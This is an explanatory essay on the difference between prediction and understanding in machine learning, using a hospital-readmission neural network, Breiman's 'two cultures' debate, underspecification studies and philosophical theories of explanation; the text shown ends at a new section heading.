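# Prediction versus understanding in machine learning research

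## What is there to predict or understand in machine learning?

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which a program works out a rule from examples, rather than a person writing it by hand. These rules often predict very well. To predict is to state an outcome before anyone has observed it, and a program can do that even if nobody can say why the outcome occurs. Understanding requires more, roughly a grasp of how one thing depends on others that lets a person answer new questions about it. Philosophers dispute what else it requires.

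The most powerful machine-learning models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with numbers set by a training program. People use them widely but cannot explain them well. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but they write that "our understanding remains primitive" and that practitioners still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. In the textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, Prince says the title is partly a joke because no one really understands the subject.

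Complaints of this kind can mean several things, because researchers can try to understand or predict many aspects of machine learning. A small example helps distinguish these meanings.

### A network that predicts hospital readmission

Hospitals in the United States lose money when too many patients return soon after discharge, so they want to know in advance who is at risk. Jamei, Nisnevich and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting all-cause risk of 30-day hospital readmission using artificial neural networks*, built a network to predict this from the records of about 324,000 stays at 20 Californian hospitals. The network takes 1,667 numbers about a patient, such as age, length of stay, medications and earlier visits, and outputs a single number, the estimated risk that the patient will be back within 30 days.

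The network has a layer of about 830 simple units, or neurons, between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that sets how strongly the neuron responds. A final unit does the same with the neurons' outputs. The weights are the network's parameters, and multiplying the layer sizes gives about 1.4 million of them. That is tiny by current standards, but already far too many for anyone to learn much by reading through them.

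The weights start as random numbers, and the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them. For this the designers need a loss, which is a number that measures how far a prediction lies from what happened. A common choice is the squared difference. If a patient did return (written as 1) and the network put the risk at 0.3, the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49; if the patient stayed at home (written as 0), it is 0.09. The training program averages the loss over a batch of patients, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

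θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the average loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Jamei and colleagues used a refinement of this rule with batches of 64 patients and went through the training records five times, adjusting the weights roughly 20,000 times.

They stopped at five passes because with more, the loss on the training records kept falling but accuracy on other patients got worse. The weights had begun to fit chance patterns in those particular records, which is called overfitting. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a network works well, so designers judge it on held-out data, which they keep out of training. Jamei and colleagues held out a fifth of the records, and repeated the process until they had held out each fifth once. A network generalises if it also predicts well on cases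 it was not trained on.

The researchers flagged the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, and 24% of them were readmitted. The figure was 21% for LACE, a standard score that hospitals compute from four facts about a patient. About one stay in ten led to a readmission, so both methods did much better than chance, but more than three quarters of the flagged patients were false alarms. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.78 and LACE 0.72.

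Held-out records usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training records, but hospitals later use the network on patients from other hospitals or later years. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish several forms of it: the mix of patients may change, the share who return may change, or the same kind of patient may face a different risk. Real shifts are usually an unknown mixture of these. In one of their tests, on the readmission of diabetic patients, the accuracy of a well-tuned standard model fell by about six percentage points on patients who had entered hospital by a route absent from the training data.

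The passage of time alone can lower performance. When Jamei and colleagues trained on records up to 2014 and tested on 2015, the 24% fell to 23%. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger decline for a network that reads doctors' discharge notes at a New York hospital system. Its AUC was 0.841 on held-out notes from the training period, 0.802 on notes from the following months and 0.787 in live use. A hospital's own decisions can also shift the data. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) points out that a discharge policy changes how long patients stay, and length of stay is one of the inputs such models use to estimate risk.

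### The patients, the network and the training process

Someone who wants to understand the readmission network might ask why patients return to hospital, how the network turns a patient's record into a risk estimate, or how training produced its 1.4 million weights. The first question is about a part of the world, the second about the trained network, and the third about the training process. Answering one may help little with the others.

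An accurate risk score can still leave a nurse with no idea what to do for a patient. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* that ranking patients by risk does not identify those whom a given intervention would help. When six physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that the New York network had correctly predicted, they judged only 27 of them preventable.

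Understanding the model does not fill this gap. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a hospital readmission model that a person can read. It adds up separate contributions, each of which depends on one or two facts about the patient and can be drawn as a graph. Its AUC of 0.783 equalled that of the best opaque method they tried. The model predicted a 93% risk for one patient, and the graphs show why. The largest contributions came from 40 hospital visits in all and 19 inpatient stays in the past year. But the model only captures associations between such facts and readmission. Heavy doses of a drug raise the predicted risk, and a doctor has to infer that the underlying illness is not responding to treatment. Caruana and colleagues state that the model is not causal.

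The same paper describes the opposite case, in which doctors understood the patients but nobody understood the neural network. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send the low-risk ones home. One system, which produced readable rules, found that asthma was associated with a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well, but it would have been a dangerous reason to send them home. Held-out data would not have exposed the problem, since those patients had received the same care. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for a simple statistical model, and they had presumably picked up the asthma pattern too. The researchers could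 have corrected that pattern, but they set the networks aside because they could not see what similar patterns the networks had learned, perhaps one for pregnant women.

A cleaner example is a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The sums themselves are fully understood, but researchers worked out only afterwards that the network solved them using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves.

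Knowing why a pattern exists can help show when predictions based on it will stop working. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a readmission model for heart failure that moves from a specialised hospital to a community one. The specialised hospital admits only patients with severe heart failure or severe asthma. Its patients with milder heart failure therefore tend to have severe asthma, which makes the two conditions look linked even if they are unrelated in the population. The link is weaker or absent at a community hospital with looser admission rules. Someone who knows how the admission policy produces the link can predict this change, which the training data alone would not reveal.

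The training process can also be predicted or understood. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, from "learning opacity", not understanding how its weights develop during training. Researchers can predict some results of training without understanding them. After a few trials, Jamei and colleagues could tell that a sixth pass through the records would probably do harm, but they had no account of why the trouble began there and not at the third pass or the tenth. One can also read the graphs of Caruana and colleagues without knowing how the fitting procedure arrived at them. Still, Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would also help explain the trained networks, which seems reasonable, since training produces them.

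### Predictions by a model and predictions about it

The word "prediction" can also refer to different things. A readmission model makes predictions about patients, but researchers also make predictions about the model. The researchers' predictions are of two kinds, one much harder to make than the other.

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) made predictions about both patients and models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. They trained networks called Comet on the records of 118 million patients to predict the next event in a medical history. To estimate a patient's readmission risk, Comet generates many possible futures, and the estimated risk is the share that include a return to hospital within 30 days. On 10,000 discharges, the largest version reached an AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best model built specifically for the task.

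Before training the Comet networks, Waxler and colleagues trained a series of smaller ones and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. According to their fit, the best network size grows with roughly the square root of the computing power, so ten times the power calls for a network a little over three times as large. They then plotted scores on medical tasks, such as predicting readmission, against training loss. They fitted an S-shaped curve to every network except the largest, to test whether the curve would predict that network's results. Across many network sizes, scores improved smoothly as loss fell. The curve forecasts average performance without requiring any knowledge of what happens inside the network. The forecast also has gaps, since the largest Comet network did worse than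 specially built models at predicting complications in patients with high blood fats, and the researchers could not say why.

We may also want to predict what a model will do in a particular case. For the readmission network, this is easy if we can enter the patient's record and run the network. It is harder when we can't, as with next year's patient who has a combination of illnesses that no one thought to try, or a situation too rare or too dangerous to stage as a test. Averages are little help here. Jiang and colleagues found that their network's accuracy varied from month to month and between hospital departments, and they left the causes to future work.

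The problem grows with language models, which learn to continue text and can then attempt almost any task that someone puts into words. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described how researchers could forecast a model's average loss from scaling laws, but not which specific abilities or outputs would appear. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reported that the accuracy of models' predictions varied widely even between tasks from the same dataset, so a good result on one question about a group of people is a poor guide to the next question about them.

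In two studies, language models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its success rate. The models had to answer without working through the task first, which may have put them at a disadvantage. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a more basic problem, in that language models' statements about their own tendencies described AI assistants in general. What other models said about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24), and newer models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

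Watching the system for longer may not show how it will act in new situations either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that two AI systems with different internal models of the world can behave identically in every situation where anyone has observed them, yet choose differently in others. An observer may still be able to rule out some choices, which is useful if those are the dangerous ones.

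### Why the designers do not automatically understand a network

People can build a model without knowing how it works because training, not the builder, sets its weights. Jamei and colleagues decided which records to use, how many neurons their network would have, how large a batch to take and when to stop, but training set all 1.4 million weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". LACE is easier to understand. Researchers derived that score from patient data too, but it adds up points for only four facts, and a person can see how much each one counts.

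A network's designers can print out every weight and, given enough patience, compute every step by hand. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a trained network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense, but argues that one still cannot know which algorithm it carries out, because the algorithm took shape during training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly argues that a complete formula for a network's behaviour describes what it does without giving a useful understanding of it.

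Jamei and colleagues called it "virtually impossible" to calculate how much each group of inputs contributed to their network's predictions, so they removed one group at a time and measured how much the AUC fell. Removing medications, the most important group, lowered it by 0.010, and removing most of the others made almost no difference. Presumably the groups overlap, and the remaining inputs make up for a missing one. The experiment gave useful information about which inputs the network could do without, but it did not show how the network uses its inputs.

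Simon and colleagues say that nothing about the learning process is hidden and that the difficulty comes from its complexity. Stein and Raidl agree, and describe some of the sources of that complexity. The outcome of training depends on the random starting weights and on the training data, and small differences can grow because every adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced. Stein and Raidl think that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these features would change how networks learn at all. Simon and colleagues expect to find regularities beneath the complexity, much as physicists can describe the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. But a law about the average behavior of networks would still not determine what a particular network will do with a particular patient.

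Machine learning has models that predict the world and formulas that forecast how well those models will do on average. Researchers are much less able to predict what a model will do in a particular case, or to explain why any of this happens. That may not matter to an engineer who only needs a better ranking of patients. But someone who claims that an AI system is safe in conditions where nobody has yet tried it is predicting particular cases outside the test data, and it is not obvious what could support such a claim. The question is what separates prediction from understanding, which of the two machine learning has, and which it needs, especially when people's safety depends on the answer.

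## What were Breiman's two cultures, and who was right?

Statisticians were arguing about prediction and understanding well before neural networks became powerful. The best-known statement of the dispute is the essay *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped invent some of the machine-learning methods he defended, accused his profession of drawing conclusions from models it had hardly tested and urged it to judge models by how well they predict.

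### Two ways to fill in a black box

Breiman pictures nature as a black box. Inputs x go in, such as the facts in a patient's record, and an outcome y comes out, such as whether the patient survives. A researcher may want to predict y for new inputs, or to learn how nature connects x to y.

One culture, which Breiman called data modelling, starts by assuming how nature produces the data. A common assumption is linear regression:

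y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + ε

Each input contributes in proportion to its coefficient b, and ε is random noise. The researcher estimates the coefficients from the data, checks that the formula fits acceptably, and draws conclusions from the coefficients. The other culture, algorithmic modelling, treats the inside of the box as unknown. Its members look for any function of x that predicts y well, such as a neural network, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

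Breiman had come to the minority view during thirteen years as a freelance consultant. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather measurements. The project failed because the final regression gave too many false alarms. In another project, his task was to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a compound's fragments. The spectra varied in length, which made the standard statistical methods awkward to apply, so he built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. He drew the questions from a list of 1,500 based on what chemists knew about chlorine. The tree was 95% accurate, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. When he described the method to a friend who was a prominent statistician, the friend first asked, "What's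 the model for the data?"

Breiman objected that data modelling draws conclusions about a formula, which apply to nature only if the formula resembles nature, and that few researchers checked this carefully. He described a study of whether a university paid women less. A statistician fitted a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 other variables, such as the number of papers published. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had shown that salaries follow a linear formula. The usual checks might not have revealed it if they didn't. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear.

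Accuracy on held-out data is a harder test, but it would not have settled the discrimination question either, because a formula can predict salaries well regardless of why gender and pay are correlated.

### Rashomon, Occam and Bellman

Breiman drew three lessons from machine learning. The first is that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. He named it after *Rashomon*, a film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 inputs for a regression, and many of the resulting regressions usually come within 1% of the lowest error but imply that different inputs matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Researchers now call such a collection of models a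 Rashomon set. These sets are awkward for data modelling because two careful statisticians can each fit a good model to the same data and reach different conclusions.

The second lesson concerns Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. A single decision tree is easy to read, and Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His own method, the random forest, grows perhaps a hundred trees on random variations of the data and takes the majority answer. On one dataset of letters, the forest cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4%. But nobody can follow a hundred trees at once, so he gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

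The third lesson is named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who coined "the curse of dimensionality" for the trouble that too many inputs cause. Statisticians usually advised reducing the number of inputs, but Breiman recommended adding more, because each addition may carry a little more information. The support vector machine, one successful method, could turn 30 inputs into about 40,000 by multiplying them together in combinations of up to four.

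Breiman argued that even if the most accurate models are unreadable, researchers need not choose between accuracy and understanding, because they can run experiments on a model without being able to read it. He took the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 facts about each. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, the standard data model for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. To find out which facts the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled one at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. Two stood out, numbers 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better, because they are highly correlated and carry much the same information. The coefficients of the logistic regression had pointed to numbers 7 and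 11 instead, but a regression on only those two had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

In a second example, with 345 liver patients, Breiman used the forest to measure how similar the patients were. The severe cases fell into two groups, one with high scores on three blood tests and one with low scores. He concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data.

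The examples show that logistic regression missed something, though they show less about mechanism. Variables 12 and 17 help predict which patients will die, but the analysis doesn't indicate whether changing either would save anyone.

### The replies of Cox and Efron

The journal printed several replies with the essay. The most critical was by the British statistician David Cox, whose model of survival times was one that Breiman thought doctors used too readily. Cox accepted, though "somewhat against the grain", that a black box can be the better choice when future conditions closely resemble those in the data. One of his examples was forecasting floods a few hours ahead. But people often need predictions for quite different conditions. Cox mentioned the future course of vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. The available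 data address such questions only indirectly, and he thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also suspected that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than weak analysis does.

Efron, a statistician at Stanford, wrote that the essay looked, at both first and second glance, like an argument against scientific insight and for black boxes with "lots of knobs to twiddle". He agreed that prediction is sometimes enough. A post office, for example, can use any method that reads addresses correctly. But the doctor who first studied the hepatitis data had also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning an exciting new method than a standard one.

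In his rejoinder, Breiman conceded more than the tone of his essay suggests. He quoted Cox's passage on vCJD and X-rays and wrote, "I agree." He thought it reasonable to build a model from scientific knowledge when data are scarce and someone has to make a decision. He objected to using data models for everything, and pointed out that a book by Cox and a co-author analysed four datasets without computing predictive accuracy. He answered Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can have in the variables it identifies as important.

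A third commentator, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, had warned that good performance on a test sample may not last. Breiman proposed refitting the model with new data when conditions change. That works for credit scores, because lenders keep collecting data on who repays. It doesn't help someone who must predict before anyone has observed the new conditions, the case that worried Cox.

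### How a false model can predict better than the true one

Breiman treated predictive accuracy as a measure of how closely a model imitates nature. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that the connection is looser than this. A model's expected squared error on a new case is the sum of three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is variation in y that no model could predict from these inputs. The bias is how far off the model's predictions would still be after averaging them over many samples of data. The variance is how much the predictions change between samples, because each sample gives somewhat different estimates of the coefficients. Someone who wants to explain tries to keep the bias low so that the model matches the theory, while someone who wants to predict only needs a low total error and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

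Suppose the truth is y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + ε, where the two inputs are independent and the inputs and noise each have a variance of 1. A researcher with 25 observations knows the form of the formula but has to estimate the coefficients. Estimating each coefficient adds roughly the noise variance divided by the number of observations, or 1/25 = 0.04, to the expected squared prediction error. The true formula has two coefficients, so its expected error exceeds the noise variance by about 0.08. A false formula that leaves out x₂ predicts better, because its excess error is only about 0.05: 0.04 from estimating one coefficient and 0.1² = 0.01 from squared bias.

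The false formula's advantage disappears with more data. The two formulas are about equal with 100 observations, and with 400 the true one has an excess error of 0.005, compared with 0.0125 for the false one. Shmueli lists other conditions that favour the false formula, such as noisy data and highly correlated inputs. Under these conditions, a researcher who uses the better predictor to decide whether x₂ affects y will get the wrong answer.

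More generally, good predictions are weak evidence of good estimates because a method can get the underlying quantity noticeably wrong and lose almost no predictive accuracy. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, considers 25 observations from a bell curve with an unknown centre. If we estimate the centre by the median of the observations instead of their average, the squared error is 57% higher. But when we use the median to predict the next observation, the error is only 2% higher, since most of it comes from the randomness of that observation, which no estimate can remove.

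Shmueli recommends treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities and reporting both for every model. Her example of a model that predicts well but explains little is Ptolemy's astronomy, which sailors kept using for navigation long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

### When equally accurate models disagree

The models in a Rashomon set can be hard to tell apart and still differ in ways that matter. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. One model correctly predicts x₁ + x₂, and another predicts 2x₁. The second model is off by x₁ − x₂, which has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, so its expected squared error is 1.02, against 1 for the true model. On 100 held-out cases, chance typically shifts the measured gap between the two by about 0.03, so a researcher could easily prefer the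 wrong one.

If someone then uses the models where the two inputs are uncorrelated, the variance of the difference is 2, so the second model's error triples to 3 while the true model's stays at 1. The models also predict different effects for interventions. If someone raises x₁ by one unit and leaves x₂ alone, y rises by 1, but the second model predicts a rise of 2.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in large neural networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The training data are then compatible with both a good model and a bad one, and researchers get one or the other by chance. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was a different problem, since any accurate model would probably have learned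 it.

In their main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers 51% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

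Larger networks were more accurate but had the same weakness. The researchers took a bigger network already trained on a much larger set of images and trained it further in 30 slightly different ways. The resulting networks averaged 86.2% accuracy on the ordinary photographs. The standard deviation was again 0.1 points on those photographs, but 1.9 points when the researchers distorted the contrast.

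They then tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on pictures from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on pictures from a new type. This evidence is weaker because only 287 pictures came from the new camera. A similar test on skin conditions suggested that the copies differed in how well they performed for patients with some skin types, but D'Amour and colleagues describe that result as exploratory.

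If many models are equally accurate, researchers can choose among them on other grounds. To choose, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests aimed at the specific behaviour users will need. Someone still has to think of the right tests. The retina researchers could do so because they knew that clinics use different cameras, which they could not have learned from the accuracy figures alone.

### Competitions and the quarrel over language

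The predictive culture owes much of its success to a way of organising research called the common task framework. An organiser sets a problem and publishes training data. Competitors submit prediction rules, and a referee automatically scores them on test data the competitors have not seen. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran machine translation research this way from the late 1980s. Netflix later offered a million dollars for better predictions of which films its customers would like. Competitors do not need a theory. They can copy whatever worked last year and improve it slightly, and over decades the small gains add up.

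Efron considers these contests a poor substitute for a theory of optimal prediction, which nobody has. The contests also test models only on data like the training data, so they cannot distinguish two models that would behave differently on other kinds of data, a limitation that D'Amour and colleagues exposed.

The most famous objection to this approach came from the study of language. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that researchers had adopted a notion of success that was "novel in the history of science", namely "approximating unanalyzed data". The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but argued that it is evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model. He also thought that Chomsky valued theory too highly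 relative to gathering facts.

The history of machine translation gives Norvig some support. Efron recounts that researchers who analysed the structure of language competed for decades with others who relied on more or less pure prediction, and the second group won. A system that translates well must have captured many regularities of the languages involved. But this inference has limits, because Shmueli showed that a model that leaves out part of the truth can predict better than one that includes it. Chomsky, moreover, wanted an explanation of why languages have the structure they do, which even a perfect translation system could fail to provide.

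### Which of Breiman's claims held up

Nearly two decades after his sceptical reply, Efron wrote that Breiman had been "more prescient than me". Algorithmic methods had come to dominate, much as Breiman's essay suggested. Efron calls the essay's advice to use more inputs an especially accurate forecast of deep learning, in which networks have millions of parameters and form their own combinations of inputs.

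The claim that accuracy and interpretability conflict has held up less well. The readable readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built was as accurate as the best opaque method they tried. In 2001, Hoadley reported that the scoring system at Fair, Isaac was both accurate and easy to interpret, but Breiman dismissed it as an exception. Whether the two conflict may depend largely on the data, since each fact in a medical record means something by itself, while a single pixel in a photograph does not.

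Breiman's most ambitious claim was that accurate models give better information about the mechanism behind the data. Efron tested it on 102 men, 52 of them with prostate cancer, using the activity of 6,033 genes in each man. A random forest trained on half the men misclassified only one of the other 51. If Breiman was right, the genes the forest relied on should be the ones that matter. Efron removed the forest's most important gene and trained a new forest, which made no errors. He then removed all 348 genes the first forest had used, and a third forest still made no errors. When he also removed the 364 genes used by the third forest, the next one made a single error.

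Very many genes are evidently weakly related to the disease, and a forest can predict it from almost any large set of them. This is convenient for diagnosis but gives a biologist very little help in deciding which genes to study. Breiman's hepatitis example had worked because two closely related variables contained nearly all the information.

Efron also found that the forest's accuracy depended on how he divided the men into training and test groups. He had first divided them at random. When he trained a forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it got 12 of 51 wrong, or 24%. He suspects that the men were numbered in the order they joined the study, and that procedures changed slightly over time. A random division hides such changes by spreading them evenly across the training and test data. Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending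 the forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer. He conjectures that methods that combine many weak clues are especially vulnerable to such changes. He offers little direct evidence for this, though a traditional regression he used to predict deaths among sick newborns did hold up better, and its error rose only from 20% to 22% in the following year.

Some statisticians doubt that there are two camps. In *Discussion of Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution by Bradley Efron*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) see "more of a continuum" between old and new methods, and expect each to improve by drawing on the other.

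Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, would divide models differently. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he recalls that in 2001 he thought Breiman was separating models that describe data from models of how the data arise, and that he was unhappy with the emphasis on prediction. But a model can belong to Breiman's first culture and still only describe data. Shmueli observes that social scientists usually test causal theories with regressions that record associations, and take the causes from the theory. The salary regression and the hepatitis forest share this weakness, although they come from opposite cultures. Neither a good fit nor high accuracy on similar data can show what would happen if someone intervened. To predict the effect of using fewer X-rays, a researcher has to know which associations in today's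 data would still hold after the change.

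## What does understanding require beyond correct prediction?

In the mid-twentieth century, the most influential philosophical theory of explanation gave it the same structure as prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and facts about the situation. Their first example is a mercury thermometer dipped quickly into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises. By law, mercury expands much more than glass when heated, and glass conducts heat slowly. The glass therefore warms and expands first, making more room for the mercury, which sinks until the heat reaches it. Anyone who knew these laws and the facts about the thermometer could have deduced the drop and the rise in advance.

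In Hempel and Oppenheim's theory, explanation and prediction differ mainly in what a person already knows. We explain an event when we know it happened and then find the laws and facts that imply it, and we predict it when we derive it from known laws and facts before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim call the difference "of a pragmatic character", and philosophers now call their view the symmetry thesis. If this thesis is right, anyone who makes correct predictions from true general laws can also explain what happens.

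### The two halves of the symmetry thesis

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel divided the thesis that explanation and prediction are symmetric into two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first and left the second open.

The philosopher Michael Scriven challenged Carl Hempel's claim that any adequate explanation could also have served as a prediction. His example was paresis, a disease that only people with syphilis develop. Syphilis seems to explain why a patient has paresis, but few people with syphilis get it, so nobody would have predicted it. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. A full explanation would include whatever made this patient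 susceptible, and a doctor who knew that could have predicted the disease. Hempel's reply is consistent, but it means that many ordinary medical explanations are incomplete.

The idea that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation matters more for machine learning than its converse. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots do not explain the fever. Hempel wondered whether this was a real counterexample, since there may be no strict law that the spots always precede the rest of the disease. A little virus injected into the cheek, for example, might produce the spots alone. He also considered a long record of coin tosses, which lets us predict the share of heads in future tosses without explaining it. Similarly, a network trained on past patients can predict outcomes for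 new patients without explaining them.

### The barometer and the flagpole

In *Explanation*, a survey of the debate, Woodward discusses several cases that caused the theory more trouble. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Once we know the pressure, the reading tells us nothing more about the storm:

P(storm | pressure and reading) = P(storm | pressure)

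The philosopher Wesley Salmon, who used this example, once hoped that such statistical relations would be enough to identify causes. Woodward points out that the same equation could hold if the reading caused the pressure and the pressure caused the storm. Both arrangements fit these probabilities, but someone could distinguish them by forcing the needle down and seeing whether a storm follows.

Barometers sometimes break, so Hempel could have said that no strict law connects them to storms. He could not give the same reply to the flagpole example. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle φ above the horizon, the pole's shadow on level ground has length s = h / tan φ. When the sun is at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, since h = s × tan φ. Both deductions use true premises and the same law of optics, but the length of the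 shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

A third example has an irrelevant premise. No man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones takes them. We can correctly deduce that he will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

### Dependence and mechanism

Woodward himself holds that an explanation shows how an outcome would have differed if other things had been different. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering a lamp would not change the pole's height. Jones would still not get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. The relevant changes are interventions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes as experimental changes to one thing that can affect the outcome only through that thing.

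An explanation of this kind doesn't need a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertiliser X₂:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula has the same shape as the salary regression that Breiman complained about. It is explanatory if a gardener who adds a litre of water gets roughly the extra height that a₁ implies. It isn't if a₁ only reflects the fact that well-watered plants tend to grow in better soil. Such formulas also hold over different ranges. The usual law for springs fails when someone stretches the spring too far, while Newton's law of gravity holds over a much wider range of changes.

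Understanding a trained network in Woodward's sense requires knowing how its output depends on its inputs and weights, and over what range of changes that dependence holds. When Jamei and colleagues removed medications from their readmission network's inputs, they learned one fact of this kind, about its average accuracy. A doctor couldn't use that fact to work out how the network's estimate for a particular patient would change with a different prescription.

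Carl Craver and other philosophers known as the new mechanists hold that understanding a system requires identifying its parts and how they work together, step by step. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Craver calls the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gives a role to channels that open and close in the cell's membrane but leaves out the molecular machinery that opens them. For the readmission network, a mechanist would want to know what different groups of neurons do and how those groups together produce a risk estimate.

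A network's designers already have a complete list of its parts, which a neuroscientist studying a nerve cell has to discover, but that list can still leave the network's behaviour unexplained. Woodward makes this point about a gas that expands into a larger container. Even if we could trace all 6 × 10²³ molecules through every collision, we would not have the explanation we wanted of the final pressure, because we would also need to know that almost any other arrangement of molecules with the same initial temperature, pressure and volume would have led to the same result. Tracing one patient's record through every weight of the readmission network would leave a similar gap. Some of Craver's critics argue more generally that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

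### Does an explanation have to be true?

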